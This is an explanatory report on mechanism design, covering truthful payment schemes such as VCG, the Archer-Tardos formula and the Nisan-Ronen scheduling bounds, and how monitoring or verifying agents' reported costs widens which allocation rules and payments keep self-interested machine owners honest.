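# Monitoring in Mechanism Design: How Observing Agents Changes Which Payments and Strategy Notions Are Feasible

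## What is a mechanism, and what does it mean for it to monitor its agents?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for people or firms who hold information the rule-writer needs and who will use it to their own advantage. Examples include auctions, procurement tenders and systems that share out computing jobs. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* stresses the field's engineering side, in that its economists design mechanisms much as computer scientists design algorithms or protocols. Most of the classical theory assumes that the designer learns nothing about the participants except what they choose to report. In models with monitoring, the designer can also check some of what participants say or do, by timing their work, asking for receipts or sending an inspector. These checks change which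 rules keep people honest and how much money those rules cost.

### Reports, outcomes and payments

Economists call the participants agents. Each agent has a private fact, its *type*, which is usually its true cost of doing what the designer wants. Each agent reports its type to the designer, truthfully or not. The mechanism consists of an *allocation rule*, which turns the reports into an outcome, such as which machine gets which job, and a *payment schedule*, which sets what each agent receives or owes. An agent's *utility* is its payment minus the cost it bears, which puts money and effort in the same units.

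An agent with true type *t* submits a report *b*, which may differ from *t*. A mechanism is *truthful*, or strategyproof, if reporting *t* gives the agent at least as much utility as any other report, whatever the other agents report. The agent therefore has no reason to lie, whatever it believes about its rivals' costs or honesty, although a lie may do exactly as well as the truth. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001), a founding paper of the computer-science side of the field, reserves "strongly truthful" for mechanisms in which honesty is the only strategy that always does at least as well as any other.

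A second requirement, the *participation constraint*, is that an honest agent never ends up worse off than if it had stayed out, which normally means that its utility never falls below zero. Other authors call it individual rationality or voluntary participation. It protects only honest agents, so a designer may let liars lose money. Some settings do without the constraint, for example when a law obliges agents to take part at their own expense (Serafino, Ventre and Vidali, *Truthfulness on a Budget*, 2019).

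The revelation principle justifies considering only mechanisms that ask agents for their types directly, even though real ones involve haggling or several rounds of bids. If every agent in a mechanism has a best strategy regardless of what the others do, the designer can ask only for types, play those strategies on the agents' behalf, and reach the same outcome with honest reports. This equivalence holds without monitoring, but it can fail when the designer can rule out only some lies. *Mechanism Design*, a 2012 conference paper by Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, gives a case in which a designer saves money by letting certain agents misreport in a predictable way.

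### One task and three machines

Suppose a designer has one task to assign, and three machines with different owners could do it. The machines would need 4, 6 and 9 hours. Running a machine costs its owner 1 per hour, so the owners' true costs are 4, 6 and 9, and each owner knows only its own figure. The designer wants the task finished as early as possible, so it assigns the task to the machine with the lowest reported time.

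The obvious payment is the reported cost, which economists call a *first-price payment*. It exactly covers an honest winner's cost, so an honest winner gains nothing. If all three owners are honest, the 4-hour machine wins, and its owner receives 4 and spends 4. If that owner instead reports 5.9, the machine still wins because 5.9 is below 6, and the owner gains 1.9, so the mechanism is not truthful. Nisan describes the reverse case, a sale in which a buyer who must pay its own bid gains by bidding a little under its true value.

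The designer can lose more than the extra 1.9, because the owner of the 4-hour machine does not know that the nearest rival needs 6 hours. If the owner guesses 7 and reports 6.9, while the 6-hour owner reports honestly, the task goes to the slower machine and finishes two hours later than necessary. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) makes the general point that when agents inflate their bids, the outcome with the lowest reported cost may not have the lowest actual cost. A designer who does not monitor the agents can remove the incentive to inflate by paying the winner the second-lowest report, here 6, but then pays 2 more than the work cost.

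### What a designer may be able to see

Nisan and Ronen observed that the standard model fits a negotiation, in which agents only communicate. Computers that accept a job must also run it, which reveals information. They therefore split the mechanism into a declaration phase, which determines who does what, and an execution phase, and let the designer pay after the execution. Most forms of monitoring use this order of events and differ in what the execution reveals.

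Monitoring can make an agent that over-reports its cost bear the reported cost. Kovács, Meyer and Ventre, in *Mechanisms with Monitoring for Truthful RAM Allocation*, study programs that compete for a computer's working memory and may exaggerate how long they will run. In their model, an agent that exaggerates has a cost of max{*t*, *b*} for the chosen outcome, the larger of its true and reported costs. An operating system could enforce this by holding back a program's results until the declared time has passed. For machines, Ferraioli and Ventre (2017), in *Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations*, suggest blocking all other work until the declared hours are up, or charging the owner for the difference. In an example from Serafino and colleagues, a traveller who claims an inflated fare must produce a receipt, and so must spend the money. In each case the designer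 only has to ensure that no agent turns out cheaper or faster than declared, which doesn't require discovering the true cost.

Catching under-reports takes a different, simpler check. Ferrante, Parlato and colleagues (2009), in *Fast payment schemes for truthful mechanisms with verification*, explain why timing the work is enough. A machine that needs 4 hours cannot finish in 3, so an owner who promised 3 cannot hide the lie. But an owner who promised 5.9 can finish in 4 and hold the result for 1.9 hours, so the designer cannot detect the over-report. In this model, an agent whose true cost for the chosen outcome exceeds its reported cost receives no payment but still bears the cost of the work.

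The two models describe the same physical events but differ in whether idle time is costly to the owner. Penna and Ventre's 2008 conference paper, *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms with Verification Yielding Optimal Solutions*, treats delay as free because the owner can use the idle hours for something else. With monitoring of over-reports, the owner cannot use those hours, so exaggeration is costly. A designer who can also catch under-reports has both checks. Kovács and colleagues make the combination harsher by cutting a program off when its declared time runs out, which amounts to an infinite cost for the owner.

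Nisan and Ronen let the designer observe more, including the actual number of hours each task took. An owner may still work slowly and bear the cost of the extra hours, but the designer can now base payments on the observed hours. In *Efficient Truthful Scheduling and Resource Allocation through Monitoring*, Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre point out that their own model differs because its payments depend only on reports.

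Detection may also be probabilistic. In the model of Caragiannis and colleagues, any agent can tell any lie, and the designer catches it with a probability that may depend on the true type, the report or both. A caught liar forfeits the payment and may owe a fine. In one of their examples, the designer can visit a machine only once, at a random moment within some margin of the finishing time its owner declared, to see whether it is still working. An honest owner always passes, since the machine is running before the declared time and idle after it. If the owner of the 4-hour machine says 5.9, a visit between hour 4 and hour 5.9 finds the machine idle too early. With a margin of 2 hours either side, that happens with probability 1.9/4, or 47.5%. This is enough to deter the lie under first-price payment, where it becomes unprofitable once the probability passes 1.9/5.9, about 32%. With a margin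 of 3 hours, the designer catches the lie only 31.7% of the time, which leaves the owner an expected gain of 0.03. A fine can make up for poor detection. If a caught owner owes 13.1 on top of the lost payment, a 10% chance of being caught removes the expected gain.

*Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2018) describes two interpretations of such a probability. The designer may have a faulty device, such as a satellite tracker that locates an agent only to within some distance and so misses small lies. Or the check may be perfect, but the designer runs it on randomly chosen agents. In that case, the probability can depend on the agents' reports but not on their true types, because the designer does not know those types when choosing whom to check.

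The remaining kind of monitoring concerns effort. An owner who has the task might neglect it, and the designer may see only a measure affected by both effort and chance, such as a reading from an unreliable clock or the quality of the finished work. The designer may have no lie to detect, only evidence about conduct, and any payment based on that evidence makes the agent's income depend partly on luck.

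The table shows what the owner of the 4-hour machine can expect under each kind of monitoring when the other two owners are honest. The designer pays the winner an amount equal to its report unless the row gives another rule. An honest report of 4 yields zero in every row, though in the last row the zero is an average.

| What the designer can see | Owner reports 5.9 | Owner reports 3 |
|---|---|---|
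| Only the reports | pay 5.9, cost 4: gain of 1.9 | pay 3, cost 4: loss of 1 |
| Over-reports | pay 5.9, cost 5.9: zero | pay 3, cost 4: loss of 1 |
| Under-reports | pay 5.9, cost 4: gain of 1.9 | no pay, cost 4: loss of 4 |
| Both | pay 5.9, cost 5.9: zero | no pay, cost 4: loss of 4 |
| Hours actually worked; pay equals those hours | pay 4, cost 4: zero | pay 4, cost 4: zero |
| One random visit within 2 hours of the declared finish | 47.5% chance of no pay: average loss of 0.90 | 25% chance of no pay: average loss of 1.75 |
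| A noisy reading of the hours, right on average; pay equals the reading | zero on average, with luck on top | the same |

Holding the owner to 5.9 hours makes the lie exactly as profitable as the truth, so the mechanism is truthful but not strongly truthful. Paying for observed hours makes every report equally good for the owner, so the designer has to hope that owners report honestly. Nisan and Ronen break such ties with a bonus that depends on how early the whole job finishes.

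Whether it is worth catching under-reports depends on the payment schedule. In the right-hand column it seems unnecessary, because an owner who is paid its own report already loses by naming too low a figure. But suppose the designer instead pays a flat 10 to whoever does the task. Every owner now wants it, and the owner of the 9-hour machine can claim 3 hours, take the task from the fastest machine and make a profit of 1. If the designer withholds payment from anyone who runs over the declared time, the same claim loses that owner 9. The flat fee then keeps all three owners honest, because an owner who would lose the task by telling the truth can only win it by claiming too few hours. A flat 10 is a high price for 4 hours of work, but the example shows that owners are tempted to over-report when they are paid what they report and to under-report when pay is fixed. A designer therefore needs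 to know how the payment schedule tempts owners to lie before deciding what to monitor.

Checks on a finished job test only the report for the machine that got the work. If the owner of the 6-hour machine reports 40 hours, the machine loses the task and never runs it, so nobody discovers the lie. Only the allocation rule and the payment schedule can discourage that lie.

### Conflicting names

The original papers use "monitoring" and "verification" for different models, and sometimes the same author uses one word for two models. Nisan and Ronen called their model, in which the mechanism observes hours, a "mechanism with verification". Penna and Ventre kept the name for a model that catches only under-reports, and noted in a footnote that their agents can delay for free while Nisan and Ronen's cannot. Kovács and colleagues then used "monitoring" for the model that deals with over-reports and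 "strong monitoring" for the one that deals with both, and classed Nisan and Ronen's "verification" as strong monitoring. Serafino and colleagues report that two earlier papers studied the over-report model under the name "verification", and call that name a misnomer.

Confusing the two senses of "verification" can lead to errors about what an agent is paid. Suppose the owner of the 4-hour machine reports 5.9 in a mechanism "with verification" that uses first-price payments. In Penna and Ventre's sense, the owner keeps the extra 1.9. In Nisan and Ronen's sense, the designer sees that the work took 4 hours and can refuse to pay for more.

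Economists also use "verification" and "monitoring" in other ways. Caragiannis and colleagues trace "partial verification" to Green and Laffont, who in 1986 modelled it as a limit on the lies an agent can tell, with a list of possible reports for each true type. Catching every under-report is roughly the special case in which the list contains only the true cost and higher ones. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), verification is an audit in which the designer picks some agents and observes their true scores directly, for instance by making them retake an exam under supervision. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses "verification" for limits on reports, much as Green and Laffont did, and "monitoring" for the production of informative signals, with no reference to exaggerated costs.

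Penalties also vary. In *Optimal collusion-resistant mechanisms with verification* (Penna and Ventre, 2014), a caught liar loses only the payment. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) note that much of the later work assumes fines large enough to make any detected lie ruinous. To interpret a theorem about "mechanisms with verification", the reader therefore needs to know which lies the designer can catch, who bears the cost of a delay and what a caught liar stands to lose.

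In this report, *monitoring* on its own means any ability to check agents' reports or actions. *Monitoring of over-reports* means that an agent who exaggerates its cost must bear the exaggerated cost. *Verification of under-reports* means that an agent who claims less than its true cost loses its payment once it has done the work. *Strong monitoring* means both together. *Probabilistic detection* covers every case in which a lie is detected only some of the time.

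## Which payments keep agents honest when nothing can be observed?

The value of a check depends on what a designer can achieve without it. In the three-machine example, a designer who sees only the reports can stop owners from inflating them by paying the winner the second-lowest report. This is a *second-price payment*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed for auctions in 1961.

The owner of the 4-hour machine gains 2 by reporting honestly. Reporting 5.9 would bring the same payment of 6, and reporting 7 would lose the task. The owner of the 6-hour machine could win by claiming 3.9, but would then receive 4 for six hours of work and lose 2. In effect, the designer offers each owner a price equal to the lowest rival report, and the owner's report only determines whether the owner accepts. An owner who reports honestly accepts exactly the offers worth accepting. Nisan proves that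 every truthful mechanism has this form: once the other agents have reported, each outcome has a price that the agent cannot influence, and the mechanism picks the outcome that is best for the agent at those prices.

Lying can also hurt the liar. If the owner of the 4-hour machine claims 5 and a rival reports 4.5, the owner misses a gain of 0.5. If the owner claims 3 and a rival reports 3.5, the owner wins the task at a loss of 0.5. Second-price payment is therefore strongly truthful, as Nisan and Ronen show.

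### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

The same idea works for many tasks, many agents and any private costs, as long as the designer wants the lowest total cost. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the designer chooses the outcome with the lowest total reported cost and pays each agent

payment = (lowest total cost if the agent were absent) − (cost of the other agents in the chosen outcome).

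For the single task, the total without the 4-hour machine would be 6 hours, and the other owners do no work in the chosen outcome, so the winner receives 6. Second-price payment is the one-task case of VCG.

An agent's utility is its payment minus its true cost. Under VCG, this equals the lowest total cost achievable without the agent, which it cannot influence, minus the total cost of the chosen outcome, counting its own true cost and the others' reported costs. The agent therefore wants the chosen outcome to have the lowest possible total cost. The designer picks such an outcome if the agent reports its true cost and may not if it lies, so lying never helps. An honest agent gains the amount by which its presence lowers the total cost, here 2. This gain can't be negative, because the designer could always leave the agent out, so VCG satisfies the participation constraint.

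VCG has two limits. The designer must find the exact minimum total cost, because using an approximation usually destroys truthfulness, as Nisan and Ronen warn. VCG also works only for objectives that add up costs. Nisan reports a theorem by Kevin Roberts that extends this second limit to every truthful mechanism when agents' costs can be any numbers and three or more outcomes are possible. Such a mechanism must minimise a total cost, with at most a fixed weight on each agent and a fixed bonus for each outcome.

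### Agents with a single cost number

Designers have more freedom when each agent's type is one number, such as its cost per unit of work. *Lower Bound for Envy-Free and Truthful Makespan Approximation on Related Machines* (2011) restates Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos's 2001 theorem for this case: truthful payments exist if and only if an agent's work never rises when its reported cost rises, and the payments are unique up to a sum that does not depend on the agent's own report.

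The argument needs only two comparisons. Hold the other reports fixed, and let *f*(*b*) be the work that an agent gets by reporting *b*. Take two possible true costs, *t* and a higher one, *b*. An agent with cost *t* could claim *b*, collect the same payment as an honest agent with cost *b*, and do the same work more cheaply. To deter this, the designer must leave the cheaper agent a profit that is higher by at least (*b* − *t*)·*f*(*b*). By the same reasoning, the dearer agent will claim *t* unless the difference in profit is at most (*b* − *t*)·*f*(*t*). Both conditions can hold only if *f*(*b*) is no larger than *f*(*t*). As the two costs move closer together, the two limits meet, so an honest agent's profit must fall at the rate *f*(*t*) as its cost rises. Its profit is thus the area under *f* above *t*, plus a constant. If an agent with a prohibitively high cost gets no work and no money,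 the constant is zero and the payment is

*p*(*t*) = *t*·*f*(*t*) + ∫ₜ^∞ *f*(*u*) d*u*.

The first term reimburses the agent. The integral is the extra amount the designer must pay because it does not know the cost, which economists call an information rent. In the single-task example, the 4-hour machine wins with any report below 6, so the formula gives 4 + 2 = 6, which is again the second price.

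Suppose an owner gets 10 units of work for a reported cost of up to 2 per unit, 4 units for a report between 2 and 5, and none above 5. An owner with a true cost of 1 is paid 32, which is 10 as reimbursement plus 10 + 12 = 22 for the area under the work curve above its reported cost, so its profit is 22. If it claimed 3, it would get 4 units and a payment of 20, for a profit of 16. An owner with a true cost of 3 earns 8 by reporting honestly and 2 by claiming 1. No payment schedule could make owners report honestly under a rule that gave more work to machines with higher reported costs.

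If the owner is the sole supplier and gets work no matter how high its report, the area in the formula is infinite, and no finite payment can be truthful and still cover every possible cost.

### The cycle test

Most types take more than one number to describe. A machine may need 3 hours for one task and 8 for another, and a second machine may be slower at the first task but faster at the second. For such agents, the designer can test an allocation rule with a graph that has a point for each possible type and an arrow from each true type *t* to each false report *b*. The arrow's weight is the extra cost an agent of type *t* would bear under the outcome for *b* rather than the outcome for *t*, and it is negative if *b* means less work. Honesty requires that the payment for *b* exceed the payment for *t* by no more than this weight.

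The payment must return to its starting value around any cycle of arrows. If the weights on a cycle sum to less than zero, this is impossible, so no payment schedule makes the rule truthful. If no cycle has negative total weight, such a schedule exists. With finitely many types, the designer can fix the payment for one type and set the payment for every other type to the weight of the lightest path to it from the first. Jean-Charles Rochet proved the general version in 1987.

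The graph below shows the owner of the first machine when the rivals report 6 and 9 and the owner's true cost could be 4, 5 or 8. The lowest report wins.

```
                    0 each way
    cost 4, wins  <------------>  cost 5, wins
          ^                             ^
          |                             |
          |  down: -4                   |  down: -5
          |  up:   +8                   |  up:   +8
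          v                             v
          +------- cost 8, loses -------+
```

An owner with cost 4 who claims 8 loses the task and saves 4, while an owner with cost 8 who claims 4 wins it and spends 8. The cycle from 4 to 8 and back therefore has weight 8 − 4 = 4. The cycle from 5 to 8 and back has weight 3, as does the cycle from 4 through 5 to 8 and back. None of the cycles has negative weight, so truthful payments exist. If a loser gets nothing, any payment to the winner from 5 to 8 works, including the second price of 6. This range exists because there are only three possible costs. If the cost can be any number, the payment must be exactly 6, so that owners with costs just below 6 want to win and those with costs just above 6 want to lose.

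Suppose instead that a report of 5 loses and a report of 8 wins. The arrow from 5 to 8 then has weight 5 and the arrow back has weight −8, so the cycle has weight −3. An owner with cost 8 needs at least 8 more for winning than for losing, but at that price an owner with cost 5 would claim 8. Monitoring over-reports would raise the weight of the arrow from 5 to 8, and monitoring makes more rules workable by changing weights in this way.

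Nisan reports that checking cycles of two types, rather than every cycle, is enough when the possible types form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible types is also possible. Lists of task times meet this condition if each time can be any non-negative number. If the set is not convex, a rule may pass the test for every pair and still fail on a longer cycle.

### Overpayment: buying a path

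Getting agents to report their costs truthfully can be expensive. Suppose a buyer wants to send a message across a network in which each edge has a different owner. One path has five edges that cost 1 each, and the only other path costs 10. Nisan and Ronen apply VCG by paying each edge on the cheapest path the cost of the best path without it, minus the cost of the other edges on the chosen path. Here each edge receives 10 − 4 = 6. The buyer pays 30 in total for a path that costs its owners 5, even though the other path costs only 10.

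Each owner collects the whole saving of 5 that the path offers over its rival, because the path is useless if any edge is missing. A single owner of all five edges would receive only 10, so the total payment grows with the number of owners. If the path had ten edges of cost 1 and the rival cost 20, each edge would receive 11 and the buyer would pay 110.

No other payment schedule avoids this if the buyer insists on the cheapest path. Each edge on the chosen path stays there with any report below 6, so by the Archer-Tardos formula, any truthful mechanism that pays nothing to unused edges must pay it 1 + 5 = 6. The buyer could charge every owner a fixed entry fee without affecting their reports, but owners of unused edges would then lose money, which violates the participation constraint.

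First-price payments would cost at most 10 if the rival path reported honestly, since the buyer takes the path with the lower reported total. But the five owners would have reason to pad their reports, and if they padded too much, the buyer would end up on the path that costs 10. Monitoring over-reports lets the buyer use first-price payments and keep the owners honest, which lowers the total payment to 5.

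### Lost performance: finishing the work on time

VCG minimises total cost, but a designer with many tasks may instead want to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last machine finishes. The difficulty arises with *unrelated* machines, where each has its own time for each task, so one machine can be faster than another on some tasks and slower on others.

VCG then amounts to a separate second-price auction for each task, and it can overload one machine. Suppose three tasks each take 10 hours on machine A and 11 hours on machines B and C. VCG gives all three to A, for a makespan of 30 hours, when one task per machine would take 11. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) uses the general version of this example, in which the ratio of VCG's makespan to the best possible makespan approaches *n*, the number of machines, as the gap between the machines shrinks.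 The ratio never exceeds *n*, because VCG's makespan is at most the total work it assigns, which is the smallest total possible. The best schedule's total work is therefore at least as large, and it is at most *n* times that schedule's makespan.

Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2 between its finishing time and the shortest possible one. Suppose there are two machines and four tasks that take one hour on either machine, and the mechanism gives each machine two tasks. Machine 1 then becomes almost instantaneous on its own two tasks and a little slower on the others. The prices it faces depend only on machine 2's report, and its current pair is now more attractive relative to every other set, so a truthful mechanism must leave it that pair. Machine 2 still works for two hours, but the best schedule would move one of its tasks to machine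 1 and finish in little more than one hour. Similar changes handle uneven splits, and adding very slow machines extends the bound to any larger number of machines.

They conjectured that the true limit was *n*, so that no deterministic truthful mechanism could beat VCG in the worst case. They proved this only for mechanisms whose price for a set of tasks is the sum of the prices for each task, and for mechanisms whose price for a set depends only on the reported times for the tasks in it. Over two decades, the general lower bound rose from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3. In 2021, a new proof gave a bound that grows with the square root of *n*.

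Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) closed the gap in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. They treat machines as points and tasks as edges, and only the two machines at the ends of an edge can do its task in reasonable time. Each pair of machines shares very many tasks, each of which takes no time on one of the two machines. Unused tasks can therefore go to the machine that does them instantly, without affecting the best makespan.

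For each task, a machine's threshold is the longest time at which it still wins the task when the other machine needs time *z*. Each machine's threshold determines the other's. If machine 1 wins only when it is at least twice as fast as machine 2, its threshold is *z*/2 and machine 2's is 2*z*. Averaged over both machines and a range of times, the threshold is at least as large as the other machine's time. So some machine, called the root, has thresholds against the other *n* − 1 machines that total at least about (*n* − 1)*z*.

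These thresholds apply to one task at a time. If the root became slower on several tasks at once, the mechanism might take some of them away. The hardest part of the proof shows that, with enough parallel tasks, one can pick one task that the root shares with each other machine so that the root keeps all *n* − 1 of them even when its times are just below the thresholds. With one more task of length *z* that only the root can do, the root works for about *nz*, while a schedule that gave each shared task to the other machine would finish in about *z*.

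The theorem covers every deterministic truthful mechanism, whatever its payments and however much computing time it uses. Christodoulou and colleagues contrast this with the case of related machines, which differ only in overall speed. There each type is a single number, and a truthful mechanism can reach the optimal makespan with unlimited computing time. They also cite Lavi and Swamy's deterministic mechanism, which achieves a ratio of 2 when every task time is one of two values, "low" or "high". The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't apply to a designer who knows the probability distribution of task times.

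It also does not cover randomised mechanisms. Nisan and Ronen had already found a randomised mechanism for two machines with a ratio of 7/4, below the deterministic limit of 2, and for many years it seemed possible that randomisation would keep the ratio small for any number of machines. In November 2026, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (*Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, 2026), Wang, Xu and Zhang (*Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, 2026), and Li proved that it cannot. Even if honesty only has to maximise each agent's average profit over the mechanism's random choices, the ratio is at least (*n* + 1)/2. The hard case again has a root that shares one task with each other machine and has one task of its own. A mechanism that treats machines alike gives the root half of each shared task on average, so the root's expected load is 1 +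 (*n* − 1)/2 when the best makespan is 1. The proofs mostly show that a mechanism cannot achieve a lower ratio by letting the allocation of one task depend on the others.

Li also gives a mechanism that attains this bound for seven or more machines. With ten machines and no monitoring, the best makespan a truthful mechanism can guarantee is therefore 10 times the optimum if the mechanism is deterministic, and 5.5 times the optimum on average if it is randomised.

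## How do payments change when the mechanism sees the work being done?

VCG keeps owners honest by making each one care about total cost, which works only because an owner's own cost is part of that total. It doesn't work for a designer who wants to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes, because an owner's own cost isn't part of that goal in the same way. If the designer can observe how long the work took, it can reimburse the owner's cost exactly and tie the rest of the owner's pay to the makespan. Nisan and Ronen used this idea to achieve the shortest possible makespan, whereas no unmonitored deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee better than *n* times that makespan on *n* machines.

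### Compensation and bonus

In Nisan and Ronen's model, the designer assigns tasks using only the owners' declarations and pays only after the work is done, when it knows how long each task took. An owner therefore chooses both what to declare and how fast to work, and each hour of work costs it 1. A mechanism is strongly truthful if an owner's only *dominant* strategy is to declare its true times and work at full speed. A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every other strategy, whatever the rivals do.

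In the *compensation-and-bonus* mechanism, the designer chooses the assignment with the shortest makespan according to the declarations. It then pays each owner

payment = (hours the owner actually worked) − (makespan, from the owner's actual times and the rivals' declared times).

The first term is the compensation and the second, including its minus sign, is the bonus. The compensation cancels the cost of the work, so the owner's utility equals the bonus, and the owner wants the makespan to be as short as possible. Working slowly cannot shorten it. If the owner works at full speed, the makespan depends on the owner's true times, the rivals' declared times and the assignment. An honest declaration lets the designer pick the assignment that minimizes this makespan, and no other declaration can lead to a shorter one.

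Other strategies sometimes tie with honesty, but each does worse in some cases. Suppose an owner needs 5 hours for a task and declares 8. If a rival declares 6 hours for that task and almost nothing for the others, the rival gets the task and the makespan is 6 instead of 5. If the owner instead declares 3 and the rival declares 4, the owner gets the task and the makespan is 5 instead of 4. Working slowly lengthens the makespan whenever the owner's machine finishes last.

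The bonus has to use the rivals' declared times because the designer's assignment is optimal for those times. If it used their actual times, a rival that declared 1 hour and then took 50 could leave an honest owner wishing it had lied to get the task itself.

*Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems* (2012) takes the same approach to sharing out goods. It assumes a verifier who can establish the true values in the chosen allocation. Its payments leave each agent's utility equal to a bonus, and it does not punish liars.

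### Two machines and three tasks

Nisan and Ronen give an example in which machine 1 needs 10, 30 and 45 hours for three tasks, and machine 2 needs 100, 60 and 100. The best schedule gives tasks 1 and 3 to machine 1, which works for 55 hours, and task 2 to machine 2, which works for 60. The makespan is 60, so each owner's bonus is −60. The table shows what the owner of machine 1 gets by being honest, by telling either of two lies, and by working slowly.

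| Owner of machine 1 | Its tasks | Its hours | Makespan | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares the truth, works fast | 1 and 3 | 55 | 60 | −5 | −60 |
| Declares 200 hours for task 3 | 1 and 2 | 40 | 100 | −60 | −100 |
| Declares 4 hours for task 2 | all three | 85 | 85 | 0 | −85 |
| Declares the truth, takes 100 hours | 1 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |

With the claim of 200 hours, the owner avoids its longest task, but machine 2 then needs 100 hours to do it. With the claim of 4 hours, machine 1 appears able to finish all three tasks in 59 hours, just under the 60 hours the best schedule takes, so the designer gives it all of them.

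The owner does best by being honest, but still works for 55 hours and then pays the designer 5. No owner would join such a mechanism voluntarily.

### Meeting the participation constraint and a budget

To satisfy the participation constraint, the designer adds to each owner's bonus the shortest makespan that the other owners could achieve on their own. This amount depends only on the other owners' declarations, so it does not change the owner's best strategy. The bonus now equals the time that the owner's presence saves, which is never negative, like an honest agent's gain under VCG.

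Without machine 1, machine 2 would need 260 hours, so the owner of machine 1 gets a bonus of 200 and a payment of 255. Without machine 2, machine 1 would need 85 hours, so the owner of machine 2 gets a bonus of 25 and a payment of 85. The designer pays 340 in total for 115 hours of work. Unmonitored VCG would give all three tasks to machine 1, pay 260 and finish after 85 hours. Monitoring saves 25 hours here, but this version of the mechanism costs 80 more.

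The designer can make the bonuses much smaller. Nisan and Ronen prove that any strictly increasing function of the bonus works equally well, because the owner still ranks its strategies the same way. A designer with a limited budget can set aside *b* for compensation and a small amount *h* for bonuses. The mechanism then chooses the assignment with the shortest makespan among those whose total declared hours are at most *b*, and scales the bonuses so that each of the *n* owners gets less than *h*/*n*. No mechanism that satisfies the participation constraint on a budget of *b* can finish earlier, because it must also cover the owners' costs and is therefore limited to the same assignments.

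In the example, the designer needs 115 for compensation to get the 60-hour schedule. With 100, it can only assign every task to machine 1 and finish after 85 hours, and with less than 85 it cannot get the tasks done at all. To stay within the budget when an owner works slowly, the designer must reimburse no more than the declared hours. The general form of the mechanism permits this because only honest owners need full reimbursement.

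Tiny bonuses, however, give owners only a weak incentive to report truthfully. If *h* is 1, the owner of machine 2 can avoid its 60 hours of work by declaring 90, and it loses less than 0.5 by lying. That loss is enough to deter the lie in the model, where owners care only about cost and payment. But an owner would exaggerate if it had some other reason to avoid the job that was worth more to it than half an hour's running cost.

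### Why the schedule has to be optimal

Finding the shortest makespan exactly can take a very long time when there are many tasks, so a designer would like to use a faster algorithm that comes close. Nisan and Ronen prove that the compensation-and-bonus mechanism is no longer truthful with such an algorithm.

Suppose the designer gives each task to the machine that declares the shortest time for it, as VCG does. In the example, machine 1 gets all three tasks and its owner's bonus is −85. If the owner declares 200 hours for task 2, that task goes to machine 2, the makespan drops to 60 and the bonus rises to −60. This lie helps both the owner and the designer because it corrects the algorithm's mistake. But to find such a lie, the owner must guess what the rivals will declare, and a wrong guess can make the schedule worse.

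The general proof starts from a case where the algorithm misses the best schedule. Each owner in turn declares a prohibitive time for every task that the best schedule gives to someone else. If honesty were a dominant strategy, none of these declarations could shorten the makespan, because an owner whose declaration did so would gain by lying. Once all the owners have done this, each task has only one machine with a reasonable declared time, yet the algorithm still hasn't found the best schedule. It must therefore have given some task to a machine with a prohibitive declared time, which an algorithm with a guaranteed approximation ratio never does.

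Nisan and Ronen found a way around this for a fixed number of machines whose task times lie between known limits. The designer rounds every time up to a multiple of a small unit and quickly computes the best schedule for the rounded times. The mechanism reimburses the exact hours but bases the bonus on the rounded ones. The algorithm is optimal for the rounded times, so the original proof still applies, and the designer can get as close to the best makespan as desired. Owners can misstate their times within a rounding unit at no loss, so the mechanism is truthful but not strongly truthful. Nisan and Ronen left open whether a fast mechanism could beat a ratio of *n* in general.

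### When a delay costs the owner nothing

Compensation-and-bonus works only if every extra hour is costly to the owner. Suppose the owner of machine 1 finishes the work in 55 hours but holds back the results until hour 60 and uses the machine for something else. Machine 2 finishes at hour 60 anyway, so the bonus stays the same, and the designer reimburses 60 hours for 55 hours of work. A designer who cannot prevent this can detect only under-reports and needs a different payment schedule.

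*The power of verification for one-parameter agents* (Auletta, De Prisco and colleagues, 2009) identifies which allocation rules this weaker check can support when each agent has a single cost number. As Ferrante and colleagues state the condition, an owner that gets no work at some reported cost must get none at any higher one. Among the reports that do bring work, the amount can rise or fall freely. Without monitoring, an owner's work may never rise with its reported cost.

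Auletta, De Prisco and colleagues adapted the cycle test to this setting in *New Constructions of Mechanisms with Verification*. The adapted test shows why the condition is enough when the list of possible costs is finite. The arrow from a true cost to a lower report disappears if that report brings work, because the designer would catch the lie. The remaining arrows lead up to higher reports or down to reports that bring no work. Every cycle has a lowest report, and only a downward arrow can lead to it, so that report brings no work. By the condition, the higher reports on the cycle bring no work either. Every arrow on the cycle therefore has weight zero, so no cycle can be negative.

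The condition is also necessary. Suppose an owner who reports a cost of 2 per unit gets no work, and one who reports 3 gets 10 units. An owner with cost 2 who reports 3 bears an extra cost of 20. An owner with cost 3 who reports 2 saves 30 and does no work that could expose the lie. The cycle formed by these two lies has weight 20 − 30 = −10, so no payments keep both owners honest.

Now suppose a rule gives an owner 4 units of work if its cost is 1 per unit and 10 units if its cost is 3. The high-cost owner must receive at least 30 to cover its cost. The low-cost owner could claim a cost of 3 and make a profit of 20, so it must receive at least 24 for its 4 units. Without monitoring, the high-cost owner would then claim a cost of 1, collect 24 and spend 12. With verification, a high-cost owner that makes this claim takes 12 hours instead of the promised 4 and receives nothing. Payments of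 24 and 30 therefore keep both owners honest under a rule that no mechanism can use without monitoring.

Monitoring can also let the payment for a given outcome depend on the agent's own report. Without monitoring it cannot, because the agent would switch to whichever report paid more for the same outcome. Ferrante and colleagues point out that verifying under-reports removes this restriction, since the designer may be able to catch the switch. In their schedule, an owner who gets work and finishes exactly when promised receives a constant divided by the reported cost. An owner who overstates the cost is paid less, and one who understates it is paid nothing.

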